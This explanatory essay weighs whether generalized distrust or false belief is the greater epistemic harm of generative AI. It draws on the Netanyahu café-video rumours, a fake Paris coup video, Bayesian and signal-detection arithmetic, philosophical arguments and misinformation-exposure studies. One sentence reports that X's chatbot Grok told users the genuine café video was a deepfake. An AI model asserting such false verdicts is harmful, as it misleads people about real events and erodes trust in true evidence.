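# Distrust or False Belief: Which Is the Main Epistemic Harm of Capable AI?

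## What does it mean to say that distrust, not false belief, is the main harm?

Generative AI systems can produce text, pictures, sound and video that people often cannot tell from the real thing. Most public worry is that people will be deceived. They may believe misinformation, which is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. They may also fall for a deepfake, a realistic image, recording or video made or altered with AI to show an event that never happened. A different worry is that people who know about convincing fakes will stop believing things that are true, or give up following public affairs. Several writers hold that this is the larger harm. The question matters in practice because a remedy for one harm can worsen the other. For example, a campaign that teaches people to suspect every video may protect them from fakes but also lead them to reject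 some genuine evidence.

In March 2026, two weeks after the United States and Israel began a war against Iran, rumours spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. He had just given a press conference by video, and social media users shared a still in which his hand seemed to have six fingers, a common flaw in AI images. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, found five fingers on each hand throughout the speech. Netanyahu then posted a video of himself buying coffee near Jerusalem and holding up both hands. Lubell and Elwelly (2026) report in *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead* that Reuters matched the room to file images of the café and established the date from the café's own pictures of the visit. Chowdhury (2026) reports in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* that three independent expert teams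 also examined the footage and found no significant sign of AI manipulation, though two university researchers whom Tuquero consulted got mixed results. Doubters then pointed to the coffee, which did not spill, and to a ring that seemed to vanish in the next day's video. Grok, the social network X's built-in chatbot, told users that the café video was a deepfake.

Three months earlier, many people had seen a fake news video in which a fictional television journalist in Paris reports that a colonel has overthrown President Emmanuel Macron. A 17-year-old in Burkina Faso made the video with AI and said he wanted to show off his skills. Nichol's *African leader fooled by fake report of French 'coup'* reports that the video had more than 16 million views, while Euronews' *Paris taken by a coup* (2025) reports 12 million. An African president whom Macron did not name wrote to him in alarm to ask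 what was happening in France.

Neither story includes a measure of how many people believed the false claim. View counts don't show how many viewers were convinced, and the 218,580 appearances of "Netanyahu is dead" that a monitoring tool counted on six platforms presumably include jokes and rebuttals. The two cases also partly overlap. Someone who rejects a genuine video of Netanyahu because they think he is dead has acquired a false belief along with the doubt, and a fabricated clip of a man like him lying on rubble was circulating that could reinforce that belief. Only someone who watches the café video and ends up with no idea whether he is alive has lost a true belief without acquiring a false one.

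### Three claims in one

The thesis that distrust is the main harm bundles together three claims:

1. AI causes few new false beliefs.
2. AI makes people doubt true information, or disengage from public information.
3. The loss from doubt and disengagement outweighs the loss from false belief.

These claims need different evidence. To test whether AI causes few false beliefs, a researcher has to estimate what people would have believed without it. An experiment in which a chatbot changes people's minds is evidence of what AI can do, but only indirect evidence of how often it happens. The claim about doubt needs the same kind of comparison, since people distrusted news and politicians long before generative AI. Deciding which harm is worse depends partly on values, so a survey alone can't settle it.

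Distrust could be the main harm even if AI also causes many false beliefs, as long as the distrust does more damage. And even if hardly anyone falls for deepfakes, it doesn't follow that distrust is the real problem, because both effects might be small.

"Main" is also ambiguous. It could mean most common, measured by counting people or beliefs. It could mean most damaging, in which case a single error can matter more than a million mild doubts. Emilio Ferrara's *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) describes an employee in Hong Kong who authorized large transfers after a video meeting with fabricated colleagues. It could mean hardest to reverse. Macron could correct a worried fellow president with one reply, whereas the rumour about Netanyahu continued even as he kept posting videos, though presidents have better ways of checking than most people do. Or it could mean most likely to contribute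 to a catastrophe. Aviv Ovadya's *What's Worse Than Fake News?* (2018) gives the example of a fabricated recording in which a world leader orders a nuclear strike. Distrust could also contribute to a catastrophe if nobody believed a genuine warning. Distrust could rank first on one of these scales and well down on another, and some of the disagreement over the thesis is probably about which scale to use.

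### Distrust, caution, partisanship and withdrawal

Generalized distrust means being less willing to accept information of all kinds, whether it is true or false and whether its source is good or bad. Several other things can look similar to an observer.

Calibrated caution means doubting more where the evidence has become weaker, and no more than before where it has not. The likelihood ratio is a useful measure of the strength of evidence. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. An anonymous clip that anybody could have generated has a ratio not far above 1, so it should change a viewer's belief very little. The café video, together with the café's own photographs and a matching interior, has a much higher ratio. Tal Hagin, an analyst whom Chowdhury interviewed, works roughly like this, and demands far more proof that an official government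 account has posted a fake than that a random TikTok video is fake. In MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019), Ovadya distinguishes caution from blanket doubt, saying that people who spread disinformation want "not for you to question more, but for you to question everything."

Many people aim their doubt only at opponents. Sam Gregory, who directs the human rights organization Witness, wrote in a Wired article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Deepfake Danger Is Less About the Videos Themselves* that factions second-guess evidence to protect their view of the world. His example is the Donald Trump supporters who dismissed Trump's concession speech after the attack on the Capitol as a deepfake. Hagin saw something similar in the Netanyahu affair. People began from the conclusion and looked for support, and when a fact-checker refuted the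 claim about six fingers, they moved to the next oddity without reconsidering. This is hardly a general loss of trust, since the same people put a good deal of trust in blurry screenshots and in Grok. The Netanyahu case is therefore at least partly ordinary partisan reasoning in new terms, even though it looks like a clear example of generalized distrust.

Disengagement means no longer following, checking or acting on public information. Doubt can lead to disengagement by tiring people out. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) quotes the researcher Alberto Fittarelli, who points out that checking everything is exhausting and that not everyone is able to do it. But people also disengage for reasons unrelated to truth. For example, a person may believe the news but stop reading it because it is grim.

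### Discernment and response bias

Psychologists who study belief in news often show people a mix of true and false items and record the acceptance rate for each kind, which is the share that people believe. From these two rates they estimate discernment, the ability to tell true items from false ones, and response bias, a general tendency to answer "true" or "false" whatever the item.

Suppose someone accepts 60% of true items and 30% of false ones. After a year of stories about deepfakes, they accept 50% of true items and 20% of false ones. Their discernment, measured as the gap between these rates, is still 30 points, but they now reject one in six of the truths they used to accept and one in three of the falsehoods.

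Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing judgements under uncertainty, separates the two quantities more carefully. Write $T$ for the acceptance rate of true items and $F$ for that of false items, and let $z$ convert a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.253, 30% becomes −0.524 and 20% becomes −0.842. Then

$$d' = z(T) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(T) + z(F)].$$

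The index $d'$ measures discernment, and $c$ measures bias, where a positive $c$ means a lean towards answering "false". In the example, $d'$ barely changes, going from 0.78 to 0.84. It rises at all only because a fall from 30% to 20% covers more of the bell curve's horizontal axis than a fall from 60% to 50%. But $c$ triples, from 0.14 to 0.42. Generalized distrust appears in data as this combination of roughly flat discernment and a large rise in bias.

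The other patterns leave different traces, or sometimes the same one. All the figures below are invented for illustration.

| Pattern | True items accepted | False items accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Generalized distrust | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Calibrated caution | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Distrust of opponents only | 50% on average | 20% on average | 0.84 | 0.42 |
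| Disengagement | 60% of half as many | 30% of half as many | 0.78 | 0.14 |

Calibrated caution also raises $c$, so researchers need to look at $d'$ as well before concluding that a stronger lean towards "false" is harmful. The partisan row is harder to identify. Suppose a person now accepts 70% of true items and 35% of false ones when the items flatter their own side, and 30% and 5% when they favour the other. With equal numbers of each, the averages are 50% and 20%, the same as the generalized distruster's, so a researcher who does not sort items by political slant cannot tell the two people apart. Acceptance rates do not measure disengagement at all, because they cover only the items that people see. An experiment that gives everyone the same headlines will miss people who would otherwise have read none.

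### From Arendt to generative AI

The idea that mass lying ends in disbelief is decades older than deepfakes. In *Truth and Politics* (1967), Hannah Arendt wrote that the surest long-term result of brainwashing is a cynicism that refuses to believe any truth, however well established. Citizens lose "the sense by which we take our bearings in the real world" rather than simply accepting the lies as truth. In a 1974 interview with the French writer Roger Errera, Arendt said that a lying government has to keep changing its lies to suit the politics of the moment, so people hear a long series of incompatible stories instead of one they could believe for the rest of their lives. They end up believing nothing, and a people that believes nothing cannot make up its mind, act or judge, so its rulers can do what they please with it.

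Arendt was describing total and consistent lying, above all in states without a free press. She thought a single lie among otherwise intact facts was much less dangerous, because it doesn't fit the facts around it and tends to be exposed. The coup video was a lie of that sort, because Macron was still in office and could answer his messages. Arendt also thought that whole nations could be guided by a web of deceptions, which is false belief on the largest scale, so her work gives the thesis only mixed support. Her argument applies to AI only if a flood of fakes from thousands of unconnected people affects an audience as a lying state does, even where honest newspapers and courts still operate. That may be true, but Arendt gives no reason to think so.

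Ovadya, a technologist who had warned Silicon Valley about an "Infocalypse" before the 2016 US election, applied the worry to AI. He opened his 2018 essay by asking whether it hurts civilization more if no one believes anything or if everyone believes lies, and left the question open. Readers most associate him with the phrase "reality apathy", although Warzel (2018), in *He Predicted The 2016 Fake News Crisis*, lists it among terms already in circulation. Wehsener (2020), in *Digital Threats to Democracy*, defines it as numbness from an overload of negative and false content, which leads people to discount the world and no longer wish to engage with it. The thesis needs to separate the effects of negative content from those of false content, and this definition combines them. Much of Wehsener's account concerns compassion fatigue, the helplessness of people who see endless disasters and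 can do nothing about them, which better fakes would do little to worsen. Wehsener drew on interviews with experts about the coming decade and reported no measurements of apathy.

By 2019 some experts were saying that doubt was the larger danger. The MIT Technology Review article begins in Gabon, where the public had not seen President Ali Bongo for months. The government disclosed that he had had a stroke, then released a video of his New Year's address. Many viewers thought he looked wrong and suspected a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as part of their motive. Forensic analysts never found any alteration. Henry Ajder, who helped write a report for the security company Deeptrace Labs, argued that the more tangible threat was people using the idea of deepfakes to make real things appear fake. Gregory feared that the powerful would do this to discredit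 footage of police killings. The benefit a person gains by falsely calling real evidence fake is usually called the liar's dividend.

The 2019 argument has two weaknesses. Gabon had a sick president and a secretive government, so people would have been suspicious without any AI. More importantly, the comparison between doubt and deception relied on Deeptrace's finding that nobody was yet known to have used a deepfake in a disinformation campaign. With so little deception to compare it with, doubt easily seemed the greater harm. That had changed by early 2024, when voters in the New Hampshire primary received robocalls in which an AI imitated a well-known politician's voice.

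In a 2023 interview with Marketplace, the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote suggested that people who warn of a general collapse of trust may do more to cause it than the technology does. If so, AI would still be an indirect cause of the distrust, but journalists and researchers would be best placed to reduce it.

Ferrara restated the argument in 2026 for systems that can generate whole conversations and identities as well as clips. He says a society can fail through credulity (believing convincing fabrications) or cynicism (believing nothing, even true evidence). The "paradox" of his title concerns cynicism, since societies may *rationally* discount digital evidence altogether as synthetic media spread. Ferrara's cynics may therefore be reasoning quite well, unlike Arendt's, who had lost their bearings. Courts, firms and newsrooms must then do extra work to establish what happened, which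 he calls an "epistemic tax". He wants researchers to measure epistemic security, roughly a society's ability to produce, share and act on reliable information under pressure. He also wants institutions to adopt provenance systems, which give a piece of media a verifiable record of its origin and any alterations.

Ferrara is often closer to the rival view than his paradox suggests. His paper is conceptual and contains no new data, and most of the incidents he collects, from the Hong Kong transfers to forged expense receipts, are attempts to deceive someone. He also describes the deeper risk as the construction of "synthetic realities", false worlds coherent enough that people inside them cannot easily see out, which is a fear about belief. His predictions are also mixed. He expects more strategic denial of real events, as the thesis predicts, but also more reliance on authenticated channels,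 which is much closer to calibrated caution than to cynicism. Whether a rational viewer would choose caution or cynicism depends on how much evidence a genuine recording still provides once anyone can make a convincing fake.

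## How can convincing fakes weaken true evidence even when nobody is fooled?

Suppose a minister is rumoured to have taken a bribe, and 20% of such rumours are true. A genuine video of the event surfaces for 60% of the true rumours, and a convincing fake surfaces for 1% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 rumours, the 200 true ones yield 120 genuine videos and the 800 false ones yield 8 fakes. A viewer who can't tell them apart by looking can still work out that 120 of the 128 videos are genuine, so on seeing one they should be about 94% confident that the bribe took place.

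Now suppose faking gets easier, and a convincing fake appears in 20% of the false cases. The 120 genuine videos are as good as before, but there are now 160 fakes among them. The viewer should be only 43% confident that a given video is genuine (120 out of 280).

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the same answer. Write $E$ for the event and $V$ for the appearance of a video. Then

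$$\frac{P(E\mid V)}{P(\text{not }E\mid V)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not }E)} \times \frac{P(V\mid E)}{P(V\mid \text{not }E)}.$$

The last term is the likelihood ratio. The odds before the video are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. When fakes are rare, the ratio is 0.60/0.01 = 60, so the odds rise to 15 to 1, a probability of 94%. When fakes are common, the ratio is 0.60/0.20 = 3, so the odds rise to only 0.75 to 1, a probability of 43%.

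A viewer who believes whatever is more likely true than not would once have believed all 128 videos and been right about 120 of them. The same viewer now believes none of the 280. They have lost 120 true beliefs and dropped 8 false ones without making any mistake in reasoning. This can happen even if they have never been fooled by a fake, or even seen one, as long as they know roughly how common fakes are.

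How much confidence a viewer loses depends on how surprising the event is. If they initially thought it 80% likely, the fall in the likelihood ratio from 60 to 3 lowers their confidence only from 99.6% to 92%. If they thought it 5% likely, their confidence falls from 76% to 14%. So fakes do the most damage to evidence of unexpected events, such as a scandal or an atrocity, where people need evidence most.

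The 20% rate is invented, and it is high. The right comparison is with how often a convincing fake appears for a false claim *of this kind*, not with the share of fakes among all videos online. That rate is probably close to zero for claims about a neighbour's wedding and much higher for claims about a leader's death in wartime. In the example, a rate just under 4% is enough to lower confidence to 80%.

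Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, based his account of deepfakes on this ratio. He argued that videos will carry less information once fakes are cheap and easy to make, according to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019). *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares and Artiga, 2022) sets out his measure, in which a signal with a higher likelihood ratio carries more information. The amount also depends on the viewer. If a forensic analyst can spot nine in ten fakes and never rejects a genuine clip, the fake rate is 2% for the analyst and 20% for everyone else, so the same clip has a ratio of 30 for the analyst and 3 for the public.

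### Recordings as a check on what people say

Fallis's argument is about what viewers learn from videos, but Rini (2020) argued in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that the damage would spread to events nobody filmed. Most of what people know about public life comes from testimony, meaning other people's word. Relying on testimony is reasonable partly because people who lie or get things wrong risk their reputations, and recordings increase that risk. Rini calls this the "epistemic backstop".

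Sometimes a recording corrects a speaker directly. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, and resigned within weeks of handing over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the investigation. Rini thinks recordings matter more for their indirect effect, which is that people speak more carefully because somebody might have recorded them. When James Comey, the FBI director Donald Trump had fired, described their private conversations in 2017, Trump hinted that he had tapes. None appeared, and many observers trusted Comey more because he had spoken knowing that a tape might exist.

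This restraint could fail if the public came to doubt recordings. Suppose a politician gains 1 unit from a lie and loses 4 if exposed, and there is a 50% chance that somebody recorded the truth. If the public would accept the recording 94% of the time, the expected loss from lying is 0.5 × 0.94 × 4 = 1.88, which is more than the gain. If the public would accept it 43% of the time, the expected loss is 0.86, which is less than the gain. More politicians then lie, and their statements become less reliable, even on matters nobody recorded.

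An obvious objection is that people have known for decades that photographs can be faked, yet testimony survived. Stalin's retouchers removed disgraced comrades from pictures, and Photoshop made such work easy. Rini's best answer is that people could check photographs against video. The fact-checker who investigated the six-fingered image of Netanyahu did this by checking footage of the whole speech, but nothing serves quite the same purpose when the video itself is in doubt.

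She also points to how quickly AI can make fakes. In 2016 a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm. The campaign replied that no camera had captured it, and journalists then found two videos from different angles. The videos were persuasive because nobody could have faked two matching ones overnight. In the bribery example, two independent videos with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 9 and raise confidence to 69%, and four raise it to 95%. But if one person can fake four videos as easily as one, the other three add almost no evidence.

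The weakest part of Rini's case is the premise that recordings have made people more honest. She says she suspects this, and offers examples but no measurements. If she is wrong, the loss of information Fallis describes remains, but the wider damage to testimony mostly disappears. Rini was also writing in 2020 to warn about the next five or ten years. Experiments can test whether people have become less willing to believe true news.

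### How far can social practices adapt?

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, thinks this worry rests on a mistaken view of recordings. For Rini, watching a video has been rather like seeing the event, and deepfakes will turn it into something like taking a stranger's word. Habgood-Coote replies that it was never like seeing. Someone who believes a news photograph relies on a profession that punishes fakers, much as someone who reads a thermometer relies on the unknown people who designed, made and maintained it. People already break that profession's norms with misleading edits and false captions. Deepfakes make the problem somewhat worse, but they do not turn video into a different kind of evidence.

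His history of photography supports him. In the 1860s William Mumler sold portraits in which the ghosts of the dead appeared beside the living. After his trial in 1869, a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later Eugène Appert sold pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune, which he had made by posing actors and replacing their heads with those of real Communards. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that everybody faked. Drawing on the historian Andie Tucher, Habgood-Coote describes how readers came to trust news photographs because journalists' norms changed, even though photographs could still be faked. In the 1880s "faking" was a neutral word for adding colour to a story. By the late 1890s reporters who wanted to be seen as professionals had turned it into an insult, and news photographers later did the same.

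This is a good answer to anyone who thinks mass faking is new or that trust can never recover from it, but it is less reassuring about the size of the loss. A fall in the ratio from 60 to 3 is only a change of degree, but it takes a viewer from near certainty to doubt. Habgood-Coote argues that anyone who thinks deepfakes make video unreliable must also distrust recordings in general, given how common faking has been. But if everybody really was faking in 1898, perhaps readers should have trusted newspaper photographs less than they did.

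The remedy also worked on people who could lose their jobs, but no editor could have fired the teenager in Burkina Faso who made the video of a coup in Paris. Habgood-Coote does have an online precedent, a hashtag that two Black women started in 2014 to expose fake accounts posing as Black people, but it dealt with a fairly narrow campaign. He also relied on good fakes being hard to make, which is now out of date. In 2022 he could point to a clumsy fake of Volodymyr Zelensky whose head sat off-centre on its neck, and he cites a journalist who needed two weeks and $552 to make a deepfake in 2019.

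Adaptation also takes time. One New York tabloid was still printing composite pictures of current events in the 1920s, a generation after reporters had begun to use "fake" as an insult. Rini accepts that societies managed before recordings existed, but nobody alive has practice living that way, and she expects people to be too credulous or too paranoid while they learn. Habgood-Coote's history doesn't really contradict this.

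He makes a stronger point in a footnote, that a society may not need a backstop if its sources can check one another. Reuters used this kind of cross-checking to confirm Netanyahu's café video, and no single item had to be beyond doubt.

### Fakes that depend on trust

Atencia-Linares and Artiga draw a different reason for optimism from biology. They agree with Fallis that deepfakes reduce the information in video, but they doubt that the loss is serious. They compare deepfakes to the harmless milk snake, which predators avoid because its stripes resemble those of the venomous coral snake. If milk snakes became too common, predators would learn to ignore the stripes. Honest signals and fakes therefore tend to settle into a stable mix. Deepfakes likewise work only while people trust video.

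The equilibrium is easiest to see with a little algebra. Let $p$ be the share of videos that are genuine, $B$ the benefit of acting on a genuine one and $C$ the cost of acting on a fake. Acting on videos pays, on average, when

$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If $B$ and $C$ are equal, the threshold is 50%, and a viewer who is 43% confident should ignore the video. If a genuine warning does three times as much good as a false alarm does harm, the threshold is 25%, and the same viewer should act on the video. Atencia-Linares and Artiga make this point with cat videos, arguing that people can keep trusting video even if most of it is fake, provided the fakes are harmless. When $p$ falls below the threshold, viewers stop responding and fakers stop benefiting, so some of them give up. Then $p$ recovers and viewers start to respond again. If anyone can become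 a faker whenever faking is worthwhile, the system settles near the threshold.

A stable mix of real and fake videos may still be bad for viewers. At the threshold, the gains and losses from acting on videos cancel out, so viewers would do about as well if they ignored video altogether. They do better only if something else limits the number of fakes. Atencia-Linares and Artiga suggest a common interest in accurate pictures, technical limits on alteration, the cost of faking, and punishment. In 2022 they could say that a convincing deepfake required a graphics processor, editing skill and a lot of footage. They conceded that people might stop relying on video if dishonest images became as easy to make as honest ones, and AI has brought that point much closer.

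The comparison also assumes that fakers want viewers to believe them. Milk snakes gain nothing if predators stop fearing stripes. But an authoritarian government that floods a country with contradictory videos, a tactic Rini describes, may be content for people to believe none of them. A politician who wants to dismiss a genuine recording may also be content for people to stop trusting recordings. Collapsing trust therefore discourages ordinary fakers but helps governments and politicians like these.

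### When doubt goes too far

Doubt is excessive when it is greater than the actual likelihood ratio supports. This can happen in at least three ways:

- **Overestimating how common fakes are.** If the true rate is 1% but a viewer believes it is 20%, the viewer will be 43% confident where 94% is warranted, and will reject 120 true videos to avoid 8 false ones. The alarming predictions that Habgood-Coote criticized in his Marketplace interview could produce this error.
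- **Treating weak evidence as no evidence.** Even with a ratio of 3, a video should more than double the viewer's confidence, from 20% to 43%. It should *lower* confidence only if false rumours produce videos more often than true ones do, which here means a fake rate above 60%.
- **Applying one level of suspicion to everything.** A viewer who doubts a friend's holiday film as much as a leaked recording of a minister is ignoring the fact that hardly anyone has a reason to fake the first.

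Some philosophers think that the mere possibility of a fake does damage, however improbable it is. They compare online video to a district full of barn façades. A driver who happens to look at the one real barn has a true belief, but many philosophers deny that the driver *knows* it is a barn. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, argues that fakes can in this way remove the warrant for a true belief, so that it is no longer knowledge. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* (2023) considers whether the philosopher Duncan Pritchard could escape scepticism by pointing out that the chance of meeting a sophisticated fake is low. It argues that this would undermine his theory, on which knowledge depends on how easily a belief could have been false rather than how probable the error was. Pritchard doesn't rely on probability because the holder of a lottery ticket is almost certain to lose,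 but doesn't know it before the draw.

This is a real dispute about the word "knowledge", but it has little bearing on how much to doubt a particular video. Studios with enough money could fake convincing footage long before AI. If the mere possibility of fakery justified disbelief, people should have stopped trusting video decades ago. Harris allows that what people believe arguably matters more in practice, because belief influences behaviour.

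### What discounting costs a community

Ball, Koliousis and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation and higher-order evidence*, simulated communities of 64 agents whose doubt was about right, since they all knew how many of them were unreliable, but not which ones. The agents had to find out whether a new option, which worked 50.1% of the time, was better than an old one that worked 50% of the time. Each agent began with a random degree of confidence that the new option was better. In each round, those who thought it probably was tried it 64 times and reported the results to everyone. A run ended when all the agents were more than 99% sure that the new option was better, when all had fallen below 50% and stopped testing, or after 20,000 rounds. With only honest agents, 489 of 500 runs reached the truth, typically after 321 rounds.

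The researchers then made some agents unreliable. Careless agents reported random results, as if tossing a fair coin, and liars reported the opposite of what they had seen. Trusting agents took every report at face value, while discounting agents gave each report a credence equal to the share of reliable agents in the community. The table shows how the 500 runs ended in each condition, and the median number of rounds in those that reached the truth.

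| Unreliable agents | Reliable share | Trusting: right / wrong / undecided | Discounting: right / wrong / undecided | Rounds to truth, trusting | Rounds to truth, discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 75% | 486 / 14 / 0 | 487 / 13 / 0 | 399 | 450 |
| Careless | 50% | 431 / 69 / 0 | 477 / 11 / 12 | 597 | 610 |
| Careless | 25% | 349 / 149 / 2 | 443 / 14 / 43 | 847 | 1,315 |
| Liars | 75% | 436 / 64 / 0 | 488 / 12 / 0 | 610 | 415 |
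| Liars | 50% | 194 / 293 / 13 | 492 / 8 / 0 | 1,118 | 633 |
| Liars | 25% | 9 / 483 / 8 | 467 / 31 / 2 | 459 | 1,238 |

In trusting communities, false reports roughly cancel honest ones when half the agents lie, and the community nearly always reaches the wrong answer when three quarters do. Discounting communities are right in more than 90% of runs in almost every condition. They do worst when three quarters of agents are careless. In that condition they still make far fewer errors than trusting communities, but they take about 50% longer to find the truth, and 43 runs end without consensus.

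Ball and colleagues describe a trade-off in which caution improves accuracy but reduces speed. Their figures only partly support this. When a quarter or half of the agents lied, discounting communities were both more accurate and faster. The 459 rounds in the last row come from just nine successful runs, so they are weak evidence about speed. In this model, moderate suspicion of deliberate deceivers does no harm, and doubt is harmful mainly when most information is worthless.

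This result is awkward for the thesis that distrust is the main harm, but the agents have an advantage over real people because they know the exact share of unreliable reports and so never overestimate it. But they can't learn whom to trust, which is the main way real people cope. The model also includes no penalty for delay, although a correct answer may be useless if it comes after an election.

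### Judging the source instead of the video

The same researchers also simulated a network of 1,005 trusting agents, using records of who emailed whom at a European research institution. Making the ten best-connected agents careless delayed the community's progress by up to 27%, and making them lie delayed it by up to 60%. Making a random quarter of the network careless delayed it by up to 81%. The team ran only ten simulations of each kind, but the comparison suggests that keeping a few central sources reliable could help a great deal.

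Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose that, in the earlier case where fakes appear for 20% of false rumours, a newspaper checks videos before publishing them. It publishes 90% of the genuine ones and 5% of the fakes. The probability that a video appears in this newspaper is then 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% if the rumour is true, and 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% if it is false. The ratio is 54, and a reader can again be 93% confident. Even if the newspaper rejected half of all genuine videos, the ratio would be 30, enough for 88% confidence, so keeping fakes out matters much more than publishing every genuine video.

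Harris (2021), in *Video on demand*, makes the same point without the numbers. A video's power to persuade has always come from its source as well as its content, so well-placed trust can offset much of the threat. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, also denies that technical quality alone makes a fake believable. Szegőfi and Heintz, in *Institutions of epistemic vigilance*, explain why readers would want such a service. Nobody can check every witness, but a reader who relies on a careful newspaper need only judge the newspaper. In their account, some newspapers took on this role in the late 19th century, when cheap print gave readers far more reports than they could assess. Provenance systems could partly fill the same role.

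Rini could reply that this concedes her point. If viewers have to trust whoever publishes a video, the video has become a kind of testimony and can no longer serve as an independent check on testimony. That may matter little to a reader who has a good newspaper and good reasons to trust it, but it matters more to a reader who trusts no newspaper, for whom the ratio is still 3. It also matters to the person filming. Rini notes that smartphone videos of police brutality have helped Black Americans convince a public that did not believe their word alone. A bystander with no reputation could once post a video with a ratio of 60, but may now first have to persuade an editor.

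## How much false information do people meet, and how much of it is made by AI?

A false story can mislead only the people it reaches, directly or through others. Exposure therefore puts a rough limit on how many false beliefs AI can cause, though it doesn't measure how many people believe what they see. The actual share of videos that are fake also determines how much people should doubt a new one.

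### Estimates from before generative AI

The best-known estimates come from 2016 to 2021, and most share a method. Researchers start with a list of websites that fact-checkers or rating companies consider unreliable. They recruit people who let software record their browsing, or match registered voters to their Twitter accounts. Then they measure what share of the news these people saw came from the listed sites. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) collected the results in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*. In the United States, misinformation made up between 0.7% and 6% of people's online news. In France it was 4% to 5%, in Germany about 1%, and in Britain 0.1%.

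The share of false information in what people see depends heavily on what researchers count as the total. Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, counted television and entertainment as well as online news. They estimated that fake news made up 0.15% of Americans' whole media diet, which is 38 seconds a day for someone who spends seven hours a day with media. News of any kind made up only about 14% of the whole diet, so fake news was about 1% of all news.

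Exposure was very uneven, however. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) found in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* that 1% of the voters they followed accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources. Average exposure in that group was therefore 80 times the overall average, while for everyone else it was about a fifth of the overall average. The heaviest consumers tended to be older, conservative and very interested in politics.

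All these figures predate ChatGPT. They are a baseline for judging later changes, not a description of what people see now.

### What the lists of bad websites miss

Counting by source produces errors in both directions. A true story on a listed site counts as misinformation, while a misleading headline in a respectable newspaper counts as reliable news. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) gives an example of the second error. In early 2021 the Chicago Tribune reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a Covid vaccination and that officials were investigating. The story was accurate, but the headline suggested that the vaccine was the cause, which nobody had established. More than 50 million people saw it on Facebook. The paper estimates that vaccine-sceptical posts that fact-checkers had not flagged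 reduced willingness to be vaccinated 46 times as much, in total, as the posts they had flagged. The flagged posts did more damage per view, but far fewer people saw them.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, also found in June 2026 that misleading use of genuine information is more common in politics than outright fabrication, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026).

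Acerbi and colleagues point out that the estimates also exclude individuals' own posts, group chats and memes, and that the rates may be higher in the global south. In India and Brazil, for example, many people get news through WhatsApp groups, which outsiders can't easily monitor. Video is also hard to track, because browsing software can record that somebody opened TikTok but not what they heard there about vaccines. Fraud isn't news, so the estimates miss it too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI-assisted scams and fake intimate images are well documented, but that systematic data on how common they are remain limited.

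### Does low average exposure mean low harm?

Two groups of researchers disagreed on this in the same issue of *Nature* in June 2024. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues argued that public debate exaggerates average exposure to false information, the role of algorithms, and social media's role in problems such as polarization. The people who see a lot of false and inflammatory content are mostly a small fringe with strong motives to look for it. Reading false stories may be more a result of their views than a cause.

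Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues replied to this kind of scepticism in *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*. One of their main examples is the false claim that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election, a claim that led up to the attack on the Capitol. Measuring exposure with a list of unreliable websites would miss much of this claim's reach, because a sitting president made it and television carried it to millions. Polls repeatedly found that most Republicans believed it, and many believers may never have visited a fake news site.

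The two groups are closer on the size of the harm than their titles suggest. A few thousand people are enough to storm a parliament. Budak and colleagues also think the risk is greatest among the heaviest consumers, and they want platforms held accountable for what those people see. The two groups disagree mainly about what counts as misinformation and whether it changes people or merely attracts those who already agree. Measuring exposure can't settle either question. Low average exposure is good evidence that fake news sites don't routinely mislead the typical voter, but it is weak evidence about small groups or falsehoods from the powerful.

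### The argument that demand is the limit

Simon, Altay and Mercier applied this research to AI in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). Their central claim is that demand, rather than supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. Anyone who wants false stories can already find more than they could read, and most people ignore them. The people who do read them tend to distrust institutions or hold strong partisan views, and they would read false stories with or without AI. If AI adds another million articles, most will therefore go unread.

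They gave a similar answer to the worry that AI will make fakes more realistic. Image-editing software had long made good fakes possible, yet many successful falsehoods used only an old photograph with a new caption. They also doubted that AI could persuade many people by tailoring messages to each of them. Of their arguments, this is the most open to challenge from recent experiments in which chatbots argue with people, though how well chatbots persuade is a separate question from how many falsehoods people come across.

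The philosopher Dan Williams made a related case in early 2024, with more emphasis on competition. People have limited attention, so they return to sources they trust, and a publisher's rivals have good reason to expose its mistakes. A propagandist therefore needs a loyal audience as well as a convincing fake, and AI supplies only the fake. Most content reaches almost nobody, and Williams notes that the median YouTube video has forty views and no likes. He adds that governments and mainstream media will have better AI than their challengers, but this is less convincing, because a fake does not need the best model. The teenager who invented a coup in Paris, for example, got at least 12 million views.

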